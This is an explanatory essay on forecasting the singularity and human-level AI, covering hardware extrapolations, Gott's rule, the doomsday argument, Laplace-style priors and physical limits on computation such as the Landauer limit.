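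He predicted a different event for 2029: human-level AI, meaning that one machine could match one person. He expected the hardware and software to exist by the end of the 2020s, and he bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. He allowed another 16 years for hardware to grow from that level to a billion times the combined capacity of humanity.

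Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the date only slightly, because price-performance improves so quickly in Kurzweil's calculation. Between the second step and the fifth, it improves by a factor of 10⁹ in about 12 to 15 years, doubling every five or six months. If brains compute 1,000 times more than Kurzweil thought, the singularity moves to about 2050, and if they compute 1,000 times less, it moves to about 2040.

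This robustness depends entirely on how steep the curve is, and real hardware has not improved that fast. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the kind of chip on which most AI systems run. The computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by 25 years. A $1,000 graphics card in 2025 performed roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI, so $1,000 of hardware would not reach 10¹⁷ until about 2050, or the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil expects in the mid-2040s until about 2125.

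Kurzweil expected the pace to increase because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg summarises it, each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, which gives exponential growth. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. The law does not explain why the replacement should arrive on time, which Solomonoff had taken on faith.

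These two levels of growth can be written as one equation. Let W be the level of technology, k its initial growth rate and g the rate at which the growth rate rises:

dW/dt = k e^(gt) W

W(t) = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Kurzweil's law gives an exponential of an exponential, which is finite on every date, so it does not produce a mathematical singularity. He says in his 2005 book that growth will remain finite, though fast enough to look like a break in history. In Solomonoff's equations, the growth rate rises with the size of the research community, and this feedback produces the infinity. Kurzweil's growth rate rises with time instead, so 2045 is not a special point on his curve.

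Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He told the *Guardian* that year that AI might still trail the best people in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, for a few years after 2029. He also said that by 2045 people would have merged with their machines and expanded their intelligence a millionfold.

Kurzweil's bet looks sounder than his reasons for making it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet sets a harder test, with interviews lasting hours. But he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain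 scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. Language models came instead from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, with little help from brain scans.

### Hardware without the software

Computing power alone has not been enough to produce human-level AI. In the late 1970s Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach a trillion operations a second in about 20 years, and by 1998 the largest machines could do a few trillion. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that passed 10 trillion, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the human brain. Vinge observed that by 2010 the fastest computers had reached petaflops, a thousand trillion operations a second, which was ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain. None of these machines ran anything close to a human mind, because nobody had the programs.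 That year Chalmers concluded that software was the biggest bottleneck and that extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Moravec has a partial defence. He claimed that AI improves as researchers get access to faster machines, so he forecast when cheap computers, rather than the fastest ones, would reach his target. For some 35 years until about 1990, AI laboratories used computers of around 1 MIPS. When that rose to 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s, robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. His hardware forecast has also held up, with cheap computers reaching his target about when he predicted. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card launched in January 2025, performs about 56 trillion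 calculations a second at standard precision and more than 100 trillion at reduced precision, though these calculations are simpler than the general instructions he counted.

Such a card is still not enough for a human-level robot, partly because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Moravec foresaw this in 1998. He described factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would process large sets of examples and copy the results into many robots. But he based his date on the cost of running a brain's worth of computation. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based her forecast on the cost of training instead.

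There has never been an agreed figure for the brain's computing power. Vinge reports that at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's view that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, so the machines could fall short by a factor of ten billion. The two extremes differ by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that difference moves the date of parity by 46 years.

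Three decades of neuroscience have not settled how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹, a million times as many, at up to 10 per cent.

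A steady rise in computing power also does not translate directly into ability. CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while both the hardware and the algorithms improved exponentially. CITP uses the chart to question whether better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. However, the shape of the line depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 per cent of the time, and every additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. Even at this steady rate of improvement, the programs overtook the world champion.

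### The audit of 2012

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute reviewed 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were scattered over many decades. More than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

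That pattern suggests that many people choose a comfortable distance and then justify it. The hardware forecasters mostly chose longer distances. Solomonoff's infinity point was 51 years away, Moravec's 1998 forecast was about 32 years out, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away in 2005. Kurzweil has kept that date for two decades, and it is now three years away.

In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, and Joel Garreau, a journalist, who had both noticed that people seemed to expect wonderful technologies just in time to benefit from them. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether the law held for AI forecasts. If it did, predicted dates would cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths. They compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no such clustering. Many dates did fall within the predictor's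 lifetime, but a 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years will probably live to that date even if the forecast involves no wishful thinking. The best-known forecasts don't fit the law well either. Solomonoff would have been about 110 in 2036, and Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045.

Another of the audit's findings, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), found that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at the prediction, and they agreed with the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working on general AI gave substantially earlier dates than other AI researchers. Knowledge of the field could explain this, but so could self-selection, since people who expect human-level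 AI soon have more reason to work on it. The error does not affect the lifetime test, which did not use the misread column.

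## From 1983: what our place in time says about how long things last

The forecasters who extrapolated population or computer speed used the present only as the last point on a curve. Another kind of forecast starts from the moment when someone asks the question. If that moment isn't special, it probably doesn't fall at the very beginning or the very end of whatever they are asking about. Inferences of this form are called Copernican arguments, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

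### Gott's rule

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, who was about to start graduate work in astrophysics, visited the Berlin Wall while on holiday. The Wall was eight years old. He knew little about East-West relations, so he assumed that he was seeing it at a random moment of its life, with an even chance that this moment fell in the middle half. In that case, the Wall would last for between a third of its current age (if three quarters of its life was over) and three times its current age (if only a quarter was over). Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he told a friend the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years; it fell 20 years later.

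The general rule appeared in *Nature* as Gott (1993), *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Let a be the age of a thing when we observe it, F the time it has left, and T = a + F its whole life. If the observation comes at a random moment, the fraction r = a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Since F/a = 1/r − 1, the future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever r is no more than 1/(1 + Y), and so:

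Pr(F ≥ Ya) = 1/(1 + Y)

There is a 95 per cent chance that r lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At the lower end, one part in 40 is over and 39 remain. At the upper end, 39 parts are over and one remains. This gives:

a/39 < F < 39a

Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, which gives our species between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, finds this range sobering because it resembles the record of other mammal species, which last two million years on average.

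Electronic computing is about 80 years old, counting from the unveiling of the American computer ENIAC in 1946. The rule gives it between 2 and about 3,100 more years. To forecast the singularity this way, we have to assume that we live at a random moment between the first electronic computer and the singularity. The singularity then falls between 2028 and about 5150, with even odds that it comes before 2106. The chance that it comes by 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, is 4 per cent, and the chance that it comes by 2045, his date for the singularity, is 19 per cent. The range is so wide that it includes every date after 2028 that the hardware forecasters proposed.

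Gott also named cases in which the rule fails. A guest at a wedding can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because she is there to see the beginning. People who ask about the singularity in 2026 may be in a similar position. Many of them ask because AI has recently become much more capable, so they aren't asking at a random time.

### Dogs, babies and baseball fans

Gott tested his rule on things whose ages were known on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. Of the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York, 40 had closed by his 2007 paper, all within the predicted limits. He also tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government then in office. The 95 per cent range was right in 295 of the 312 settled cases, or 94.55 per cent.

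The physicist Carlton Caves thinks such tests confirm only the trivial fact that, in any large group of things observed at random moments, about half will be in the first half of their lives. It doesn't follow that a particular thing of known age has an even chance of lasting as long again. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves imagines a baseball fan who applies the rule to the people sitting around him. The fan would tell a 60-year-old that she has a 50 per cent chance of living to 120, and the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the next day's game.

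The mathematics behind this is short. Let S(t) be the probability, before we observe anything, that a thing lasts at least t years. Once we know its age, we discard the lifetimes that are already too short and rescale the rest:

Pr(F ≥ Ya, given age a) = S((1 + Y)a) / S(a)

This equals 1/(1 + Y) for every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means the prior probability of a total lifetime T falls as 1/T². Dogs and people don't have lifetimes like that. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by members of his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time of the bet, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 under his own rule. He declined the bets, and all six dogs were dead by 2008.

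Gott answered that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He has always accepted that better information gives better predictions. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Accounting for elections, term limits and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and he served another 2,795. No such records exist for intelligent species, so Gott uses a prior that favours no particular timescale, from which he recovers his rule.

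The two men disagree less than the bet suggests. Caves also thinks the rule is the best choice when nobody can identify any timescale in the problem, but he adds that this is rare for human institutions. We can identify a timescale for AI. The price of computation has halved every few years, and a research programme that depends on it has a timescale of years or decades, even if its end is very uncertain. The same applies to the survival of humanity. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, objects that we know a great deal about what might end our species, so we are never in the state of ignorance that Gott's rule requires.

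### The doomsday argument

Another version of the argument does take into account what we already know. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983, the year he published his hard-steps model of evolution, but he did not publish the argument. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie set it out in 1989 and became its main defender. This version uses birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births, instead of the calendar.

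Bostrom explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A fair coin flip determines which urn we get, and we draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the other, so we should now be 99.999 per cent sure that we have the ten-ball urn.

Now suppose that there are only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Give the small total a prior probability of 1 per cent, on the strength of whatever we know about wars, asteroids and epidemics. Bostrom puts our birth rank at about 60 billion, and other estimates are above 100 billion. The exact figure makes no difference as long as it is below 200 billion, since both totals then contain a person with that rank. If we reason as if we were a random human,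 the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion under the small total and 1 in 200 trillion under the large one. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(small | rank) = (0.01 / 2×10¹¹) / (0.01 / 2×10¹¹ + 0.99 / 2×10¹⁴) ≈ 0.91

The probability of the small total has risen from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Its odds began at 1 to 99, and learning the birth rank multiplied them by 1,000, the ratio between the two totals. Bostrom's own example rises from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Someone who began at one in a million would end at only about one in a thousand.

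People spread their beliefs over many possible totals, but the argument always shifts probability towards the smaller ones, and the shift can be very large. Gott put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonisation would mean at least a billion times as many people in the future as in the past. Leslie took the argument as a reason to work harder at preventing disasters, since the prior probabilities depend partly on what people do.

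"Soon" could mean several centuries here. If 100 billion people have been born and 100 billion are still to come, the last of them will be born in about 770 years at today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year. A change could therefore be very likely before 2800 and still very unlikely before 2045.

### When the series ends with a successor

The calculation concerns the total number of humans ever born. That number could stop growing through extinction, or without a catastrophe if people change into, or give way to, beings outside the reference class, the set of observers from which we treat ourselves as a random draw. On that view, our early birth rank is evidence that something will end the series of human births, and either extinction or a singularity that replaces humans with machine minds would end it.

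Bostrom lists this among the conclusions that the argument leaves open. If our descendants become "posthumans" outside the reference class, he writes, the argument shows only that the transition will probably happen before the total number of humans who have ever lived becomes vastly larger. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, the futurist Alexey Turchin says he thinks the natural reference class is the people who know about the doomsday argument. They are few and their history is short, so the class could end by the middle of this century, though he notes that this need not mean human extinction. In the same abstract he also infers a high probability of extinction this century, which doesn't follow from the end of the class alone. Leslie didn't argue for an early singularity, but his rules allow the inference, because he accepted either counting descendants of "godlike intelligence" as human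 or leaving them out.

Gott draws the opposite conclusion because he counts intelligent machines as observers. If a discovery made in our century created intelligent machines that flourished for a billion years, nearly all the observers in our lineage would be born after it, and it would be very strange for us to be among the few born before it. Gott writes that anyone who expects such a future should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine?"

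Three hypothetical futures show exactly what the disagreement is. In the first, humans die out after 200 billion births. In the second, machines replace humans after the same number of births, and the total number of observers reaches 200 trillion. In the third, humans continue without being replaced until 200 trillion have been born.

| Future | Prior | After the birth rank, if only humans count | After the birth rank, if machines count too |
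|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 1% | 9.9% | 91.0% |
| Early replacement by machines | 9% | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| A long human future | 90% | 0.9% | 8.2% |

Our birth rank makes an early singularity very likely if we count only people, but almost impossible if we count machines too, even with the same priors. When we count only people, the evidence doesn't change the prior ratio of one to nine between extinction and replacement. It also doesn't favour a singularity after which people and machines coexist for a million years, since people would continue to be born. A future in which people stop ageing and have very few children would fit the argument well, because it could last a long time with few additional births.

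### Who belongs in the reference class?

The result depends heavily on the reference class, so defenders of the argument need a reason to prefer one class to another. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, regards this as the argument's biggest problem. He points out that if our descendants will colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains, and the reference class excludes such people, the argument may not lower the chance of colonisation at all.

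Leslie first suggested that the choice of reference class makes little difference, because many people will live in the next few centuries if nothing goes wrong, and there is little chance that machines will by then have taken over human thought in a way that would lead anyone to call them human. Bostrom replied that many who had studied the matter, including Moravec and Kurzweil, expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century. Leslie's second answer was that we may choose whatever class suits our question, provided we adjust the prior probabilities to match.

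Bostrom's counterexample to this concerns people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose this group will die out exactly when humanity does. The two endings are then the same event and must have the same prior probability, yet the doomsday calculation gives a different answer for the group than for humanity. Gott's rule has the same problem. Humanity is 200,000 years old and the group is 73, so the rule gives a 50% chance that the end will come within 200,000 years and also a 50% chance that it will come within 73.

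*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a defence of the doomsday argument, holds that the problem rests on a misconception.

Its author, born at about 56 degrees north, could place himself in many different groups of people and count how many members of each were born farther south. In every group, his rank gives a fair estimate of how many were born farther north. The estimates differ, but nobody finds this troubling because they concern different groups. According to *Apocalypse Now?*, classes in time look suspicious only because we can see past landmarks, such as the discovery of DNA's structure, but not future ones. This is a good answer when the classes end at different times, but it doesn't resolve Bostrom's example, in which the two classes end at the same time and the estimates contradict each other.

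Some choices of reference class are clearly bad. A class that includes rocks is too wide, and a class of everyone born on or after one's own birthday is too narrow, since it would make each of us expect the end within days. Bostrom finds many acceptable choices between these limits, and he suspects that part of the choice will always be subjective. Classes with and without machine minds both clearly fall within this range.

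### Two ways to imagine the draw

A second dispute is about whether our existence is evidence. The doomsday argument relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Bostrom's name for the idea that we should treat ourselves as a random draw from our reference class. That class contains only observers who actually exist, whether in the past, present or future. If 200 billion humans ever live, then under SSA we should treat ourselves as a random draw from those 200 billion.

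The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further assumption that, other things being equal, our existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. We then reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers who might have existed, so a world with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as many chances to include us.

Olum (2002), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses SIA to block the doomsday argument. In the example above, the odds of the small total against the large one change as follows:

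1. The prior odds are 1 to 99.
2. We exist, which favours the large total by a factor of 1,000. The odds become 1 to 99,000.
3. Our birth rank is below 200 billion, which favours the small total by a factor of 1,000. The odds return to 1 to 99.

The cancellation is exact for any pair of totals, because SIA multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its number of observers, and updating on our birth rank divides it by the same number. Caves's objection to Gott works the same way. A thing that lasts longer is more likely to be in progress when we happen to look, which offsets the smaller chance of catching it at one particular age.

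SIA has a counterintuitive consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, equally well supported. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first. Most people think that he can't know this by reasoning alone, and that he should change his mind if the experiment favours the first theory.

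SSA also has problems beyond the choice of a reference class. Bostrom collects its odd consequences for cause and effect in a paper listed in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography. In one case, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will follow. Adam resolves to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, he and Eve will be the first two of billions, which is extremely improbable under SSA, so he should be confident that a deer will come.

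*The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that someone who accepts the doomsday argument is presumptuous in much the same way as the philosopher. She becomes almost certain about the distant future without observing any of it, though she concludes that there will be few observers rather than many. This weakens the case for preferring SSA on grounds of modesty, but it doesn't establish SIA. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that anyone who rejects the doomsday argument needs another reason to do so.

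Neal proposes that each of us use everything we know, including all our memories, and ask how likely it is on each hypothesis that somebody with exactly that knowledge exists. As *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) explains, this probability is higher if humanity lasts longer, so the doomsday shift disappears, and there is no reference class to choose. But Neal's method favours larger populations, so it is open to a version of the presumptuous philosopher objection.

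Hanson rejects the random draw altogether. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, he supposes that population grows exponentially until doom at 10ᵈ people, with every value of d between 0 and 20 equally likely at the start. Today's population is about 10¹⁰, so d must be at least 10. The values from 10 to 20 remain equally likely, so the median forecast is d = 15, which means population will grow another 100,000-fold before doom.

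Bostrom, who did more than anyone to state the doomsday argument carefully, also thinks it fails. Under SIA, our birth rank doesn't change the odds that other evidence gives for the date of a singularity. Under SSA, it can shift those odds a lot in either direction, depending on whether machines count, and there is no agreed way to decide that. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has since tried to avoid the cancellation under SIA by starting from our apparent influence over the future instead of our birth rank, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Doomsday rings twice* describes.

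### Laplace's rule and the age of AI research

Forecasters can also use elapsed time without imagining themselves as random observers. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumes at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

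For AI, let a trial be a year of research and a success the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The chance of n failures in a row, averaged over all values of p, is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that m more years bring no success after n have already failed, and so:

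P(success within m years) = m / (n + m + 1)

Turchin notes that this is in effect Gott's rule. Under Gott's rule, the chance that something of age n ends within m years is m/(n + m). The two formulas differ only by the 1, which Gott's lacks.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, starts from Laplace's rule. It defines AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. The field of AI dates from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without achieving AGI. Given that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 at 20 per cent.

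The same rule would have told the people at Dartmouth that they had a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Nobody should have believed that, however little they knew about AI. The summary on Open Philanthropy's website speaks of "severe problems" and describes a wider family of rules in which Laplace's is a special case. Davidson's rules let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability f, the chance of success in the first year. In the simplest of them, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(1/f + n), and the chance of success within m years is very nearly:

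m / (1/f + n + m)

(The exact denominator is smaller by 1, which matters for Laplace's f of 1/2 but hardly at all when f is small.)

To choose f, Davidson looked at how often people had achieved other ambitious technological and scientific aims. With f = 1/300, and counting from 1956, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is:

16 / (300 + 64 + 16) ≈ 4%

The answer depends mostly on f. A value of 1/100 gives 9 per cent, while 1/1,000 gives 1.5 per cent. In the formula, 1/f has the same effect as extra years of failure, so choosing 1/300 adds 300 imagined years to the 64 real ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the framework by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes another setting, the number of "virtual successes", which equals 1 in this formula.

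Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed increase in the amount of research, or in the computing power available to researchers, instead of as a year. Both have grown quickly, so each year contains more trials and AGI becomes more likely in the near future. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, and other reasonable choices gave between 1 and 18 per cent.

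A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the framework useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* at the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the framework's forecast for AGI was too late. He argued that the number of people interested in AI timing is growing, so most of them will live shortly before AGI arrives. If their number doubles at a steady rate, a typical one lives only one doubling before AGI. But people could have reached the same conclusion at every earlier stage of the growth. Hanson's objection to the doomsday argument also applies. Histories in which the growth lasts longer include more people, so a typical person across all possible histories need not live near the end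 of her own.

Davidson meant his figures as a prior, a starting point before considering the details of AI. The calendar version leaves out what AI systems can do, what they cost to train and how fast they are improving. From 2021 to 2026, language models went from writing passable paragraphs to solving research problems in mathematics. But if no system has yet met his demanding definition of AGI, the formula counts those years as six more failures, and the chance of success in the next year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

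## From 1961: how far physical law lets computing grow

Unlike Davidson's calendar prior, Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts need computation to keep getting cheaper for decades, and the laws of physics limit how far that can go. The forecasts depend on how much growth comes before the limit. Sceptics who object to the singularity in general often argue that nothing grows for ever, which is true but doesn't tell us when growth will stop.

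### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that a computer must give off heat whenever it discards information. His simplest example is a bit stored as a particle in one of two hollows, the left for 0 and the right for 1. Someone who knows where the particle is can reset the bit to 1 without losing energy. She leaves the particle alone if it is already on the right, and otherwise pushes it over the hump and recovers the energy as it rolls down the other side.

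A computer can't do this, because it applies the same push whatever the bit holds. Without friction, the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. If the same push could bring the particle to rest on the right from either position, then in reversed time a particle at rest on the right would have to end up in two different places, which is impossible. A reset that works for both starting positions therefore needs friction, which makes heat.

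Entropy, which measures the number of physical states a system could be in, gives the amount. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has twice as many possible states as a bit that is certainly 1, so resetting it lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit. Landauer did not claim that any device could reach this minimum. Cooling the chip below room temperature doesn't lower the total energy needed, because even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder chip saves.

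### Twenty-eight doublings, or eight

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If an operation erased a single bit, the distance to the Landauer limit would be:

7 × 10⁻¹³ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁸ ≈ 2²⁸

The energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). At that rate, 28 doublings would take about 75 years, until almost 2100.

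The real distance is much shorter. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes in 32 bits and gives out 16, so each operation loses at least 16 bits, which removes four of the doublings. The chip also has to switch many transistors to produce the answer. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 of them for each 4-bit operation. Present chips discard the stored energy at every switch, and a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, because random thermal motion would keep flipping bits held at the Landauer energy itself.

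The wires on a chip also use energy, probably already more than the transistors do, because the chip has to charge or discharge a wire every time the signal it carries changes. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the charge that a centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

Combining the ranges for all these quantities, Ho and colleagues arrive at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement in efficiency over the H100. That is 7.7 doublings, or 21 years at the present rate, so this kind of chip would reach its limit in about 2044. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, which could make the date six years earlier or later.

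This ceiling also limits how cheap computation can become. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the efficiency ceiling, and electricity prices stayed the same, computation would cost about 2,300 times less than in August 2023. Kurzweil's figure for the mid-2040s, 10²⁶ operations a second for $1,000, is a trillion times what a $1,000 graphics card could do in 2025.

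The Landauer limit is also a problem for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast. Even if each operation erased only one bit, $1,000 of the hardware he predicts would give off 290 kilowatts of heat. One year's production of it, performing 10³⁵ operations a second, would give off 290 terawatts, roughly 15 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy from all sources. His figures could therefore be reached only with computers that erase almost no information.

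### Computing without erasing

Such computers are possible in principle. Landauer described a logic device with three inputs and three outputs that keeps enough information to undo its steps. But he doubted that a whole machine of this kind would be useful, because it would fill its memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would release the heat it had avoided.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear a computer's record of its steps without losing information at any point. Because the record follows from the input, the computer can copy out its answer and then run backwards, undoing each step until the record is blank and only the input and the answer remain. This takes about twice as many steps and a good deal of extra memory.

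With reversible computing, the Landauer limit applies only to the bits that a machine erases, so 28 doublings would no longer be the maximum. Some erasing would remain, because correcting errors means erasing the faulty bits. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues leave these circuits out of their estimate because chip makers would have to redesign their products substantially to use them.

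Earlier mistakes about this limit are a reason for some caution about the others. In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, which turned out to be true only of operations that lose information. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote that most of the field's initially plausible conjectures had been wrong, and he included his own mistakes.

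### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run, even if it gives off no heat. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a maximum of mc²/h bits a second for a computer of mass m, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Critics said he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

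Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, later proved a similar bound. With each operation, a computer has to move into a state that a measurement could reliably tell from the one before. A quantum state is a sum of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state becomes fully distinct when these parts have drifted far enough out of step for its overlap with the old state to be zero. If E is the average energy above the lowest possible level, the overlap can be zero at time t only if:

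0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h

So the change takes at least h/4E. A system that alternates between two states can reach this limit, while one that runs through a long series of different states can go at most half as fast. Adding one joule of energy to a computer therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

Memory has a limit too. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein imagined dropping an object into a black hole, whose own entropy grows with the energy it swallows. If the object held too much entropy for its size and energy, the total would fall, against the second law of thermodynamics. In bits, the most that an object of energy E and radius R can store is:

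I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is h/2π. For a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

*The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) explains that whether the bound holds depends on how one defines energy and entropy. One proposed counterexample divides a sphere into thin shells with conducting walls and places a single photon in one of them. Adding shells increases the number of places the photon might be, so the entropy rises while the photon's energy stays much the same. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein replies that one must count the energy of the whole system. Walls that can confine the photon must contain charged particles, whose mass provides more than enough energy to satisfy the bound. He later conceded in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* (2014) that the bound was too weak to help anyone planning a real computer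 memory.

### The one-kilogram laptop

In 2000 Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only physical law limited it. He applied the limit on how fast a system can switch between two states to the computer's entire mass-energy, mc², and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. For memory, he calculated the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy, which gave about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below Bekenstein's bound.

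The machine would be a ball of plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. Nobody knows how to control such a machine, and Lloyd did not predict that anyone would build it.

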